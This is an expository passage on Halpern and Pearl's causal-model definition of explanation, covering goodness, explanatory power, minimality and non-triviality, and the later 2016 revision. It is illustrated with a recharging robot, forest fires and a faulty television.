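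We can complete both of these by adding a fact, but some partial explanations have no completion. Halpern and Pearl describe a television that has sound but no picture. The picture tube may be faulty, or there may be an unknown fault, which the model represents only by an exogenous variable. If both faults are present, a working tube would not bring the picture back. Contingencies change only endogenous variables, so they can't remove the unknown fault, and the faulty tube is not a cause in that context. If this context has a probability of 0.1 given a faulty tube, the faulty tube has a goodness of 0.9 as an explanation. Adding facts can't raise this to 1, because an explanation can't include exogenous variables.

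Suppose the modeller now adds an endogenous variable that copies the unknown fault. A contingency can then switch the fault off, and the faulty tube and the unknown fault each become a full explanation, although nothing about the television has changed. Halpern and Pearl compare this to the way people have introduced gods to explain the inexplicable, and to the way doctors name clusters of symptoms and then use the names as explanations. A high goodness can thus depend partly on which variables the modeller chose to make exogenous and which endogenous.

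### Explanatory power

Even a goodness close to 1 does not guarantee a useful answer. Suppose a listener considers it barely possible that the forest burned without oxygen, thanks to some other gas. The listener is then not certain that there was oxygen in the air, but this is very probable and a very good partial explanation of the fire. It is still of little use, because forests also have oxygen around them when they don't burn.

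To express what is wrong with this answer, we need to return to Pr⁻, the listener's probabilities without the knowledge of the outcome, which also cover contexts where the outcome does not happen. Gärdenfors measures the power of an explanation by how much it raises the probability of the outcome:

Pr⁻(φ | X = x) − Pr⁻(φ).

Chajewska and Halpern prefer to divide the first probability by the second. A rise from 0.000001 to 0.01 is far more impressive than a rise from 0.500001 to 0.51, though the differences are equal. The choice doesn't affect how explanations of the same outcome rank, since Pr⁻(φ) is the same for all of them. Halpern and Pearl therefore work with Pr⁻(φ | X = x) alone. Oxygen has little power by this measure, because learning about it hardly changes the probability of a fire, while learning that an arsonist dropped a match changes it a lot.

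The falling barometer, however, still has high power as an explanation of rain. Halpern and Pearl propose to count only the contexts in which the fact helps to bring the outcome about:

Pr⁻(K′ | X = x).

The barometer's fall does not cause rain in any context, so its power drops to zero. For a full explanation, K′ is all of K, and the two measures agree.

(Eiter and Lukasiewicz use "explanatory power" as another name for goodness, which is a different quantity. Goodness uses the probabilities after the outcome is known, and power uses those from before.)

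In the robot example, suppose the listener at first gave recharging a probability of 0.2. The five contexts then had a fifth of the probabilities listed above: 0.10, 0.02, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.02. Let the other 0.8 be split into 0.06 for (1,0,0), 0.24 for (0,1,0) and 0.50 for (0,0,0).

The battery is low with probability 0.20. It is low and the robot recharges with probability 0.14, so Gärdenfors's conditional probability is 0.14/0.20 = 0.70. The low battery is a cause of recharging with probability 0.12, so Halpern and Pearl's measure is 0.12/0.20 = 0.60. The difference comes from (1,0,1), where the low battery accompanies the recharging without causing it. Here are the results for five candidates:

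| Candidate | Probability before | Probability after | Goodness | Pr⁻(φ given X = x) | Pr⁻(K′ given X = x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near = 1 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Low = 1 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Low = 1 and Service = 0 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Low = 1 and Near = 1 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Service = 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The odd pair from earlier, a low battery with no service due, shows that goodness and power can differ. It is a full explanation for someone who has seen the robot recharge, but for someone who hasn't, there is still a good chance that the robot has no dock nearby and won't recharge.

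### Probability against goodness and power

"A dock was near" is the most probable candidate in the table, but it has the lowest goodness and power. Adding the low battery raises both to 1 and lowers the probability. This trade-off is usual, since adding a fact can never make an explanation more probable. Halpern and Pearl see no obvious way to resolve it and leave it as an open problem.

Earlier approaches mostly judged explanations by either power or probability alone. Gärdenfors ranked them by power and ignored their probability. The usual approach in artificial intelligence was to pick the most probable state of the world given the evidence. Chajewska and Halpern show the problem with each, using a bag of 100 coins in which 99 land heads nine times out of ten and one lands tails nine times out of ten. Someone draws a coin at random, tosses it and gets tails. The explanation "it was the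 tails coin" has great power, since it makes tails about eight times as likely as before, but its prior probability is only 0.01. "It was one of the heads coins" still has a probability of about 0.92 after the toss, so it may well be true, but it hardly explains the result because it makes tails less likely than before.

Choosing the most probable complete state of the world has a further drawback, which Chajewska and Halpern illustrate with an example from Pearl. Given some symptom, a patient is healthy with probability 0.8 and has a fatal disease with probability 0.2. If the model also includes eight equally likely holidays that a healthy patient might take, each healthy state has a probability of only 0.1, so the fatal disease becomes the best explanation of the symptom.

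Multiplying power by prior probability can never favour a longer explanation over a part of it if power is the ratio of the two probabilities of the outcome. By Bayes' rule, the product is then the probability of the explanation given the outcome, and a longer explanation is never more probable than a part of it. For the low battery, the ratio is 0.70/0.20 = 3.5, and multiplying it by the prior of 0.20 gives back the 0.70 in the "after" column. Similarly, if a sheltered lawn is wet, "it rained" always scores at least as high as "it rained and was very windy", even when rain alone seldom reaches the lawn.

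Chajewska and Halpern instead keep an explanation's power and prior probability separate, and rank one explanation above another only if it scores at least as high on both. In the robot's case, "the battery was low and a dock was near" ranks above "a service was due" because it has equal power and a higher prior probability. But the dock alone, the battery alone and the two together can't be ranked against each other, because those with more power have a lower prior probability. They concede that an ordering that leaves so many explanations unranked seems too weak.

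Fixing the trade-off between an explanation's probability and its explanatory gain would make every pair of explanations comparable. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) does this by adapting a measure that I. J. Good proposed in 1968, in which a parameter γ sets how much weight probability gets relative to explanatory gain. However, somebody has to choose γ, and the choice can determine which explanation ranks higher.

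Harding and colleagues judge explanations by their use to the listener. They define the goodness of an answer as the reward the listener can expect after hearing it, minus the reward they could have expected without it. Suppose the thatched house burned down because of both its roof and the drought, and Bob is deciding whether to replace his own thatched roof. Hearing about either cause would rule out one of his four models, but only hearing about the roof would help him decide. Probability and power therefore matter only as far as they affect what Bob does.

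However, the speaker must know or guess what the listener has to decide. When the speaker has no basis for a guess, Harding and colleagues suggest imagining a game in which the listener picks one variable to change and scores if the change would reverse the outcome. The score is averaged over all the contexts, so it depends on the causal model and not on which context is actual. Every explanation in the table would therefore have no value for a listener who already knows the robot's rule.

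## Minimality

EX1 and EX2 let an answer contain more than it needs. "A service was due and the battery was low" passes both for the listener who has seen the robot recharge, because a due service is a cause wherever it occurs and mentioning the battery as well doesn't change that. The third of Halpern and Pearl's conditions excludes such answers:

- **EX3.** X is minimal, meaning that no proper subset of X satisfies EX2.

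For every proper subset X′ of X, Eiter and Lukasiewicz require some context u in K where X′ = x′ is true but is not a weak cause of φ. Here x′ gives the variables in X′ the same values as x does.

Halpern and Pearl require every proper subset to fail EX2, while Eiter and Lukasiewicz require that for each proper subset there is a context where it holds without being a weak cause. The two versions are equivalent because one such context is enough to make the subset fail EX2.

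For "the battery was low and a dock was near", we need two such contexts. Dropping the dock leaves Low = 1, which is not a cause in (1,0,1), and dropping the battery leaves Near = 1, which is not a cause in (0,1,1). The empty set is also a proper subset, but it can never be a weak cause because, with no facts to change, AC2 would require the same contingency both to prevent the outcome and to leave it in place. So the pair is minimal. "A service was due and the battery was low" is not minimal, because Service = 1 passes EX2 on its own.

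AC3, the minimality condition for actual causes, compares a set with its subsets in a single context. Only two contexts in K, (1,1,0) and (1,1,1), have both a low battery and a nearby dock. In both, each fact is a cause by itself, so the pair fails AC3. The pair therefore isn't an actual cause of the recharging in any context, although it explains it.

An answer that is minimal for one listener may be too long for another. A listener who can see a dock is left with the contexts (1,1,0), (1,1,1) and (0,1,1). Low = 1 is a cause in both contexts where it holds, so it is now an explanation alone and the pair fails EX3. Halpern (2024), in *Mathematical Explanations*, gives a similar example using a later version of the definition. A forest fire needs both lightning and a match, and the listener already knows that lightning struck. The match alone then explains the fire, so adding the lightning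 violates minimality.

### Fewer facts, more contexts

A set can pass EX2 when its subsets fail, because a shorter answer is true in more contexts and EX2 tests it in all of them. "The battery was low, a dock was near and a service was due" is true in one of the five contexts in K. "The battery was low and a dock was near" is true in two, and "the battery was low" is true in three.

Adding a fact leaves fewer contexts to test, but in some models it can still turn a pass into a failure. Halpern and Pearl remark that adding arbitrary facts to an actual cause gives a weak cause. This is true for Low, Near and Service, which do not affect one another, but not in every model.

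Consider a staircase light that is always on while an alarm sounds. Otherwise it is on if an odd number of its three switches are up. People work one switch by hand, and the other two go up when the alarm sounds and down when it stops:

- Auto1 = Alarm
- Auto2 = Alarm
- Light = Alarm or (an odd number of Hand, Auto1 and Auto2 are 1)

A listener who sees the light on knows that the alarm is sounding, the hand switch is up, or both. When the alarm is sounding, no switch can make a difference unless the contingency silences it. The updated (2005) test then gives these results:

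| Candidate | Passes EX2? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hand = 1 | yes | With the alarm silent and the other switches down, the light depends on the hand switch |
| Hand = 1 and Auto1 = 1 | no | Silencing the alarm puts Auto2 down, which leaves two switches up and the light off |
| Auto1 = 1 and Auto2 = 1 | no | If the hand switch is down, silencing the alarm again leaves two switches up |
| All three | yes | With the alarm silent, the light is on if all three are up and off if all three are down |

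The pair Hand = 1 and Auto2 = 1 fails for the same reason as the pair in the second row. Every pair therefore fails, so a search that started with all three facts and tried to drop one would stop immediately. But the three facts are not minimal, because Hand = 1 passes on its own. To be sure that EX3 holds, we may have to check every proper subset, and ten facts have 1,022 nonempty ones.

Dropping one fact at a time does work for a related kind of explanation in machine learning. A sufficient reason for a classifier's output is a set of input features that, fixed at their actual values, guarantees the output whatever values the other features take. Fixing more features can't undo the guarantee. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) gives a method that starts with all the features and removes them one by one until removing any other would break the guarantee.

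The method is no longer safe if the features only have to make the output probable, because fixing another feature can lower the probability. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) point out in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that finding a minimal set is then NP-hard even for decision trees, which roughly means that no known method is always fast. Fast methods do exist for decision trees when the features must guarantee the output.

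Under Halpern and Pearl's conditions, a shortened answer may also be trivial, because it is true in every context in K. Suppose the listener already knows that a service is due. "A service was due and the battery was low" still passes EX1 and EX2, and the listener is unsure whether it is true. EX3 requires dropping the battery, which leaves only what the listener already knows. Dropping the service instead leaves Low = 1, which fails EX2 in (1,0,1). So no part of the answer is an explanation, although the whole answer violates only EX3. Eiter and Lukasiewicz attribute the difficulty of deciding whether an explanation exists to this interplay between minimality and non-triviality.

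### What minimality removes

EX3 excludes "the robot recharged and the coin landed heads", which Gärdenfors's account allowed. Recharging is trivially a cause of itself, so Recharge = 1 satisfies EX2 on its own. Any single fact that satisfies EX2 is minimal, so EX3 does not exclude Recharge = 1. Only the fourth condition does, because the listener already knows that the robot recharged.

Chajewska and Halpern considered another repair, limiting what may appear in an explanation, for example by allowing only diseases to explain symptoms. They object that someone would have to justify the limits. Irrelevant facts could also remain within them. If the coin has no bearing on recharging, "a service was due and the coin landed heads" raises the probability of recharging exactly as much as "a service was due", so Gärdenfors's measure scores them equally. EX3 rules out the longer explanation because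 the service satisfies EX2 without the coin.

However, EX3 does not remove every fact that did nothing to bring the action about. One example is the odd answer "the battery was low and no service was due". The low battery alone fails in (1,0,1). The lack of a service alone (Service = 0) holds only in (1,1,0), where it is not a cause of recharging. The lack of a service stays in the answer because it rules out (1,0,1).

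### Minimal but not smallest

"A dock was near and no service was due" is an explanation for the same reason. This listener therefore has four explanations in terms of Low, Near and Service:

- a service was due
- the battery was low and a dock was near
- the battery was low and no service was due
- a dock was near and no service was due

EX3 gives no reason to prefer any of the four answers, including the first, which is the shortest. Bassan and colleagues call an explanation subset-minimal if no proper subset of it is an explanation, and cardinally minimal if no other explanation has fewer members. A cardinally minimal explanation is always subset-minimal, but the reverse does not hold. All four answers are subset-minimal, but only the first is cardinally minimal.

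Insisting on the smallest explanation would be a mistake here, although Bassan and colleagues cite a widely held principle that smaller explanations are easier to interpret. In (1,1,0), the shortest answer is false because no service was due. The smallest explanation can also be harder to find. For decision trees, finding a smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard, while fast methods can find a subset-minimal one.

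### "Either A or B"

All these answers join facts with "and". People also give answers like "either a service was due or an operator ordered it, but I don't know which". Halpern and Pearl do not allow causes of this form. Günther follows the philosopher Carolina Sartorio in disagreeing, and *Disjunctive Antecedents for Causal Models* extends causal models to allow such causes. Halpern and Pearl's argument assumes that all the facts are known, so it is weak when applied to explanations. They admit that "either A or B" can make perfect sense as an explanation, but they exclude it because of two difficulties.

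One concerns what the listener already knows. Suppose the robot also recharges whenever an operator orders it to. A listener who sees it recharge knows that the battery was low with a dock near, or a service was due, or an operator gave the order. This statement is true in every context in K, so it can't be an explanation. But if we leave out any one of the three, the listener no longer knows the statement is true, and it would count as an explanation. With twenty possible reasons for recharging, a list of nineteen would count as an explanation even though the full list would not. Halpern and Pearl call this distinction "artificial, to say the least".

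The other difficulty is that EX3 has no obvious counterpart for "or". Dropping B from "A and B" weakens the statement, whereas dropping it from "A or B" strengthens it.

Halpern and Pass have since proposed a version of minimality based on logical implication, in which an explanation is minimal if it does not imply any strictly weaker statement that would also be an explanation. They define minimal causes the same way, and for statements that contain only "and", the results are the same as before.

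Allowing "or" in causes can bring back irrelevant facts. In (1,1,0) the low battery is a but-for cause of recharging. So is the weaker statement "the battery was low or the coin landed heads", because making it false requires making the battery full. If the modeller allows this statement, the low battery is no longer a minimal cause.

Halpern and Pass leave the choice of allowed statements to the modeller, and say they are still trying to understand its effects. In the story of Suzy and Billy, for instance, "Suzy's rock missed or Billy's rock missed" is true, because Billy's rock did not hit the intact bottle. If the modeller allows us to hold this statement fixed, we can keep it true by having both rocks miss. The bottle then survives, and Billy's throw counts as a cause of its shattering.

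Halpern and Pearl's own remedy is to add the disjunction to the model as a variable. In the version of the forest fire where one match is enough, we can replace the two arsonists' variables with a single variable that equals 1 if at least one of them dropped a match. "There was an arsonist" is then a single fact, which can explain the fire without specifying who dropped a match. The modeller has to decide which disjunctions to represent as variables.

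### The choice of variables

EX3 compares sets of facts, and what counts as one fact depends on the variables. In the story of the April rain and the June fire, Halpern and Pearl use one variable for the electrical storms, with four values: no storms, a storm in May only, a storm in June only, and storms in both months. "There were storms in both months" is then a single fact, and it explains why there was a fire.

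Suppose we instead use a separate variable for each month. A storm in either month is enough for a fire at some point, so "there was a storm in May" satisfies EX2 by itself. "There were storms in both months" now consists of two facts and fails EX3, although the weather is the same.

The same change would weaken EX3 in the robot model. If one variable with eight values replaced Low, Near and Service, "the battery was low, a dock was near and a service was due" would be a single fact and therefore minimal. An explanation could even include the coin again, if a variable had "a service was due and the coin landed heads" as one of its values. EX3 can remove an irrelevant fact only if the modeller has given that fact its own variable.

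A rule that always chose the smallest explanation would depend on the variables too. It would reject "the battery was low and a dock was near" in favour of "a service was due". But if the modeller added a variable that was 1 exactly when the battery was low and a dock was near, the rejected explanation could be stated as a single fact, and the rule would accept it. EX3 would accept the two-fact version with or without the new variable.

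Halpern and Pearl do offer some guidance on choosing variables. They think of each equation as a distinct mechanism that someone could alter without altering the others. By this standard the coin and the maintenance calendar belong in separate variables, and so, arguably, do the storms in May and June. The two arsonists also act separately, but the remedy for disjunctions merges them so that an answer can leave out which of them dropped a match. The modeller therefore decides how much detail an answer should contain, though one might have expected EX3 to partly determine this.

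## Non-triviality and what the listener already knows

An answer can satisfy EX1, EX2 and EX3 and still tell the listener nothing. "The robot recharged because it recharged" is one. Halpern and Pearl exclude it with their last condition:

- **EX4.** (M, u) ⊨ ¬(X = x) for some context u in K, and (M, u′) ⊨ X = x for some context u′ in K.

The context u ensures that the listener does not already know the facts. By EX1, the robot recharges in every context in K, so Recharge = 1 cannot meet this requirement.

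The context u′ ensures that the listener considers the facts possible. EX2 tests a candidate only in contexts where it is true, so a candidate that is false throughout K passes automatically. A listener who can see that there is no dock considers only the contexts (1,0,1) and (0,0,1) possible. Without this half of EX4, both "a dock was near" and "the robot did not recharge" would explain the recharging to that listener.

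In *Causal Explanations*, Borner (2023) considers it worse to break the possibility requirement than the knowledge requirement. A fact the listener already believes can still explain something, but one they believe to be false can't, in their view, have caused anything. Of these two requirements, the later version of the definition keeps only possibility compulsory, and it counts an explanation the listener already knows as trivial, as Halpern and Pass put it.

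### Facts that follow from the outcome

EX4 also stops oxygen from explaining a forest fire. Suppose that

Fire = Oxygen and (Match or Lightning).

Oxygen is then a but-for cause of every fire, and "there was oxygen" satisfies the other three conditions. But anyone who knows this equation and sees the fire also knows that there was oxygen.

This is the right result for a forest, but it is less convincing for a fire in a laboratory chamber from which technicians had pumped out the air. There, "oxygen got in" seems a good answer. But if fires need oxygen, K again contains only contexts with oxygen, so EX4 excludes the answer. The modeller can avoid this by adding variables for the ways oxygen might have entered, such as a cracked seal or an open valve. The listener doesn't know which of these happened, so either can be an explanation.

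In this framework, a listener knows everything that is true throughout K, whether or not they have worked it out. Borner argues that this standard is too high for people, and that an explanation that omits everything they could in principle deduce gives them riddles to solve.

Mathematics is the extreme case. One good explanation of why 4373 is the sum of two squares is that it is prime and leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. By Fermat's two-squares theorem, every such prime is the sum of two squares. But both facts are true in every causal model, so everyone counts as knowing them. Halpern therefore adds "impossible" models to K, in which 4373 isn't prime or leaves a different remainder, to represent the uncertainty of someone who hasn't done the arithmetic. Such models could presumably also represent the uncertainty of a robot owner who knows the rule but hasn't worked out what it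 implies.

### Different listeners, different explanations

If the robot's display already shows that the battery is low, the listener can rule out (0,1,1) and (0,0,1), which leaves three contexts. "A dock was near" failed EX2 only because of (0,1,1), so it is now an explanation by itself. The table lists the explanations in terms of Low, Near and Service for listeners who know the robot's rule, have seen it recharge and may know one other fact.

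| What else the listener knows | Contexts left | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All five | Service due; battery low and dock near; battery low and no service due; dock near and no service due |
| The battery is low | (1,1,0), (1,1,1), (1,0,1) | Dock near; service due; battery low and no service due |
| A service is due | (1,1,1), (1,0,1), (0,1,1), (0,0,1) | Battery low and dock near |
| No dock is near | (1,0,1), (0,0,1) | None |
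| No service is due | (1,1,0) | None |

In the last row only one context remains. No fact can be both true and false in a single context, so nothing can satisfy EX4. This listener can work out that the battery was low and a dock was near, so needs no explanation. Similarly, in the April rain story, someone who knows about the rain and the storms in both May and June doesn't need an explanation of the June fire. The listener who knows that no dock is near has two contexts left but needs no explanation either, because a service is due in both.

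"The battery was low and no service was due" is still an explanation for the listener who has read the display. EX4 applies to the whole answer, so an answer may repeat something the listener knows as long as the rest is new. Here the listener learns that no service was due and can infer from this that a dock was near.

Someone who knows that a service is due already has a complete reason for the recharging. "The battery was low and a dock was near" still counts as an explanation for them, because it might be a second reason. EX4 requires an answer to be new to the listener, even if they no longer need one.

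To use any of this, the robot has to know what its listener knows. If it wrongly assumes that the owner has read the display, it may say only that a dock was near. The owner will then still consider (0,1,1) possible, where the nearby dock had nothing to do with the recharging. *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation* (2020) criticises Halpern and Pearl for not discussing such mismatches between explainer and listener, or whether the explainer's own beliefs are adequate.

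### Inexplicable events

Every event has a cause in this framework, even if the only cause is the event itself. Because of EX4, however, some events have no explanation. Halpern and Pearl think this fits the way people talk about "inexplicable events".

In one of their examples, a television has sound but no picture, and it may have a faulty tube, an unknown fault or both. Whenever the unknown fault is present, the missing picture has no cause except itself. "The tube was faulty" is therefore only a partial explanation, and "there was no picture" fails EX4. There is no other candidate explanation, so the missing picture is inexplicable.

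If the listener is sure that two faults never occur together, the faulty tube becomes a full explanation, but only a possible one. If the unknown fault in fact caused the missing picture, the listener's only explanation is false, and there is still no true explanation for it.

The robot's behaviour becomes inexplicable in the same way if the modeller leaves servicing exogenous. The equation still works, but no contingency can cancel a service. The low battery and the nearby dock no longer count as a cause in (1,1,1), so together they fail EX2. They are a partial explanation, with a goodness of 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, under the probabilities used earlier for the five contexts. Making Service endogenous again makes them a full explanation again and adds "a service was due" as another.

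A modeller can do the same for the television by naming the unknown fault, which Halpern and Pearl compare to explaining things by gods. The definition does not distinguish the two cases, but the robot's owner can look up the maintenance calendar, change it, and use it to predict when the robot will next recharge. From the name "unknown fault", the television's owner learns only that something other than the tube went wrong.

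### Can a known fact explain?

People often call a fact an explanation after they learn it. An owner wondering why the robot recharged opens the maintenance log, finds that a service was due and says, "That explains it." By then she knows that a service was due, so EX4 excludes this fact as an explanation. Halpern and Pearl reply that it is an explanation relative to what she knew before she opened the log.

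This reply works if she saw the robot recharge before she read the log. But she might have read the log in the morning and the robot recharged at noon. Before she read the log, she didn't know that the robot would recharge, so EX1 fails. After noon she knew about the service, so EX4 fails. The service was therefore never an explanation for her, although it seems just as good an answer as before. To count it as one, we would have to imagine that she saw the robot recharge without having read the log. That is reasonable, but K would then no longer describe what she actually knew at any time.

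Borner gives the example of a ranger who explains a forest fire by saying that lightning struck and the forest was very dry. It would be strange to reject this explanation just because the listener already knew that the forest was dry. But "lightning struck and the owls slept badly" is a bad explanation because the owls had nothing to do with the fire. Borner concludes that known facts do much less harm than irrelevant ones. A program that generates explanations can reasonably leave out known facts to save time, but a program that judges other people's explanations should allow them.

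This seems the better view. An owner who has read the robot's display already knows the battery was low, so "the battery was low and a dock was near" is slightly longer than necessary. Most people would still accept it, but it fails EX3 of Halpern and Pearl's definition because the nearby dock is now enough to explain the recharging.

### Listeners who don't know the rule

So far the listener has known how the robot works. For other listeners, K consists of pairs (M, u) of a model and a context, which Halpern and Pearl call situations, and an explanation is a pair (ψ, X = x) of causal information and facts. The causal information restricts the models: it must hold in every context of a model M, not only in those the listener considers possible. The four conditions become:

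- **EX1.** The outcome happens in every situation in K.
- **EX2.** X = x is a weak cause of the outcome in every situation in K where X = x is true and ψ holds in the model.
- **EX3.** The pair is minimal. No other pair satisfies EX2 with the same facts or fewer and with causal information that rules out no further models.
- **EX4.** X = x is false in some situation in K and true in some situation in K.

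Suppose a new owner has seen the robot recharge and considers two rules possible. One is the real rule, and the other is that the robot recharges only when a service is due. K contains nine situations, five under the real rule and four under the other. "The battery was low and a dock was near" fails EX2 by itself, because under the other rule these facts may be true without having caused anything. It passes if we add that a low battery and a nearby dock make the robot recharge, or

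ψ = [Low←1, Near←1](Recharge = 1).

This holds in every context under the real rule, but under the other rule it fails whenever no service is due, which rules out the second model. "A service was due" needs no such addition, because a due service causes recharging under both rules.

Halpern and Pearl's example is paresis, a disease that the philosopher Michael Scriven discussed in 1959. It develops only in people who have had syphilis for a long time, but few of them get it, and Scriven said that nobody knew of any other relevant factor. Syphilis seems to explain paresis even though nobody could have predicted paresis from it, which has caused trouble for many other accounts of explanation. Halpern and Pearl's model has one endogenous variable for syphilis and one for paresis. Paresis depends on syphilis and on an exogenous variable for a person's disposition to develop it.

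A doctor who knows this model and sees a patient with paresis can infer both the syphilis and the disposition, and so needs no explanation. For someone who doesn't know how paresis arises, the explanation is the pair (ψ, syphilis), where ψ describes the model.

EX4 causes a problem here because it mentions only the facts. Suppose an owner can see that the battery is low, a dock is near and no service is due, but doesn't know whether the robot follows its real rule or simply recharges whenever it passes a dock. She needs to be told the rule, but no pair can satisfy EX4 because she already knows all the facts. The same applies to Mr Johansson's friend, who knows that he worked with asbestos but not that asbestos causes cancer. Halpern and Pearl say in their introduction that an explanation for such a listener may include a causal model of the connection, but their formal condition doesn't allow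 this.

EX4 seems simple to repair. It could require one situation in which the facts and ψ both hold, and another in which they do not both hold. The owner could then learn that, unless a service is due, the robot recharges only when its battery is low. This, together with the low battery she has already seen, would explain the recharging.

The causal information may also be statistical. Chajewska and Halpern suggest telling someone who knows about Mr Johansson's job that 70% of people who work with asbestos develop lung cancer. Halpern and Pearl express such statements by adding probabilities to the causal models themselves. These probabilities are separate from the listener's uncertainty about which situation is the actual one. For example, an owner can be certain that the robot fails to notice a dock one time in ten.

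### Judging an answer by its use

Harding and colleagues do without EX4 altogether. They borrow a model of conversation from linguistics and psychology, the rational speech act framework, and apply it in three steps:

1. A literal listener hears "because X = x" and rules out every situation in which X = x was not a cause.
2. A speaker who knows the actual situation chooses the answer that would lead this listener to the best decision, after subtracting the cost of giving and understanding the answer.
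3. A pragmatic listener, who knows that the speaker chooses this way, also draws conclusions from what the speaker left out.

They measure how good an answer m is by how much it improves the pragmatic listener's decision:

Goodness(m) = Σₐ π(a | m)·R(a) − Σₐ π₀(a)·R(a).

Here R(a) is the reward for action a in the actual situation, π(a | m) is the probability that the listener chooses a after hearing m, and π₀(a) is the probability without an answer. (This is unrelated to Halpern and Pearl's goodness of a partial explanation.)

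A fact the listener already knows can score well by this measure. For example, Bob is late to meet Charlie, who is cross. Bob knows that his lateness is one cause, but wonders whether Charlie would have minded it if Bob had remembered Charlie's birthday. He thinks yes and no are equally likely. He wants to apologise for forgetting the birthday only if it mattered, and the right apology is worth 1 to him and the wrong one −1. Their friend Alice has time to name only one cause, and says, "Because you were late."

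A literal listener would learn nothing from Alice's answer. But Alice would have mentioned the birthday if it had mattered, so Bob concludes that it didn't and gets a reward of 1. Without her answer he could only have guessed, for an expected reward of 0, so the answer has a goodness of 1.

Even the repaired EX4 would exclude this answer if we took it literally, since Bob already knew that he was late and that his lateness was a cause. One could say that Alice really conveys that his lateness was enough by itself, which is new causal information. That describes what Bob learns, but we need the conversational model to show how he gets it from her words. Harding and colleagues admit that the time limit is contrived, but defend it on the ground that no real explanation can list every cause.

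If the owner has read the robot's display, the explanation "because the battery was low" also contains a fact she already knows, but she can still conclude from the word "because" that a dock was near.

Harding and colleagues agree that speakers usually do better to cite something new, but they derive this from how useful an explanation is to the listener. In the story of the thatched house, suppose Bob already knows the drought was a cause and is wondering whether to replace his own roof or move somewhere wetter. Hearing about the roof will help him decide, but hearing about the drought again won't.

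They treat minimality in a similar way. Bob comes home to find some of his milk gone, and knows that Charlie, Dana or both took it. In fact both did. "Charlie took some" satisfies all four of Halpern and Pearl's conditions, while naming both roommates violates EX3. But Bob wants to talk to everyone responsible, so the longer answer is more useful. Confronting both roommates gives Bob a reward of 1, and confronting only one gives him 0. If he starts out thinking the three possibilities equally likely, hearing only about Charlie makes a literal listener equally likely to confront Charlie alone or both, for an expected reward of 0.5. Alice should therefore name both unless the longer answer carries a penalty at least 0.5 larger.

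This account handles these examples better than fixed conditions do, but it requires more information. A robot needs only K to check EX4, but to calculate how good an answer is, it also needs the listener's probabilities, possible decisions and rewards, and the costs of the available answers. Harding and colleagues also assume that the speaker knows the actual situation and wants only to help, though they say future work could drop both assumptions.

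They leave to future work explanations that introduce something the listener has never thought of, a case that matters for inexplicable events. Their model can't represent these explanations because all the situations the listener considers possible contain the same variables. They acknowledge that such explanations are often the most useful. If an owner has never heard of robots being serviced, Service isn't a variable in any model the owner considers, so the owner can't assign even a low probability to Service = 1.

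## The later definition, which requires the explanation to guarantee the outcome

"The battery was low and no service was due" meets all four of the 2005 conditions, yet a robot in that state won't recharge unless a dock is near. In *Actual Causality*, Halpern changed the definition so that an explanation has to be enough to bring the outcome about. Relative to a set K of contexts, X = x is an explanation of φ if it meets these conditions:

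- **EX1(a).** In every context in K where X = x and φ both hold, at least one fact in X = x is part of an actual cause of φ.
- **EX1(b).** (M, u) ⊨ [X←x]φ for every context u in K. That is, setting the facts by intervention produces the outcome.
- **EX2.** X is minimal, meaning that no proper subset of X satisfies both parts of EX1.
- **EX3.** X = x and φ both hold in some context in K.

The explanation is nontrivial if it also meets a further condition:

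- **EX4.** X = x is false in some context in K where φ holds.

"Actual cause" here follows the modified definition, which tests dependence only while holding other variables at their actual values. Halpern (2025) applies these conditions to mathematics in *Explanations of Mathematical Statements*, and Halpern and Pass restate them in their 2025 paper.

The numbers have moved since 2005, so "EX2" in one paper may be "EX1(a)" in another:

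| Requirement | 2005 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome happens in every context in K | EX1 | dropped |
| The facts cause the outcome where they hold | EX2 | EX1(a), relaxed |
| Setting the facts produces the outcome throughout K | none | EX1(b) |
| No fact is superfluous | EX3 | EX2 |
| The listener considers the facts possible | EX4 | EX3 |
| The listener does not already know the facts | EX4 | EX4, for nontrivial explanations only |

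The outcome no longer has to happen throughout K, so K can describe what the listener thought possible before seeing the robot recharge. McAreavey and Liu (2023) read K this way in *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations*.

### The robot with eight contexts

A listener who knows the robot's rule but hasn't seen what it does considers all eight contexts possible. A listener who has also seen it recharge considers only the five in which it recharges. The table applies both parts of EX1 to each listener. EX1(a) gives the same result for both listeners because it tests only contexts in which the robot recharges.

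| Candidate | EX1(b), eight contexts | EX1(b), five contexts | EX1(a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low = 1 | fails | passes | fails |
| Near = 1 | fails | passes | fails |
| Service = 1 | passes | passes | passes |
| Low = 1 and Near = 1 | passes | passes | passes |
| Low = 1 and Service = 0 | fails | fails | passes |

With eight contexts, Low = 1 fails EX1(b) in (0,0,0). No dock is near and no service is due there, so draining the battery gives (1 and 0) or 0 = 0, and the robot does not recharge. In the five remaining contexts, the robot recharges when we set Low to 1, because in (1,1,0) the battery is already low with a dock nearby, and in the other four a service is due. But Low = 1 still fails EX1(a) in (1,0,1), where only the service causes the recharging.

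The odd answer in the last row fails for both listeners. If we set Low to 1 and Service to 0 in (1,0,1), the robot stays on its route. "A dock was near and no service was due" fails in the same way in (0,1,1). That leaves two nontrivial explanations, "a service was due" and "the battery was low and a dock was near", compared with four under the 2005 conditions.

### Lightning or a match

EX1(a) requires only that some fact in the explanation be part of an actual cause. Halpern illustrates why with a forest that either lightning or a match can set on fire. The listener considers all four combinations of lightning and match possible. When lightning strikes and an arsonist also drops a match, only the two together are an actual cause.

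If an explanation had to contain a whole actual cause, "lightning struck" would fail in that context. EX1(a) lets us add the match to complete the cause without adding it to the explanation, so lightning and the match each explain the fire on their own.

In a wetter forest that burns only if there is both lightning and a match, each is an actual cause of the fire by itself. But neither guarantees a fire alone, so only the two together satisfy EX1(b). The causes and the explanation therefore differ, as they did with the two arsonists.

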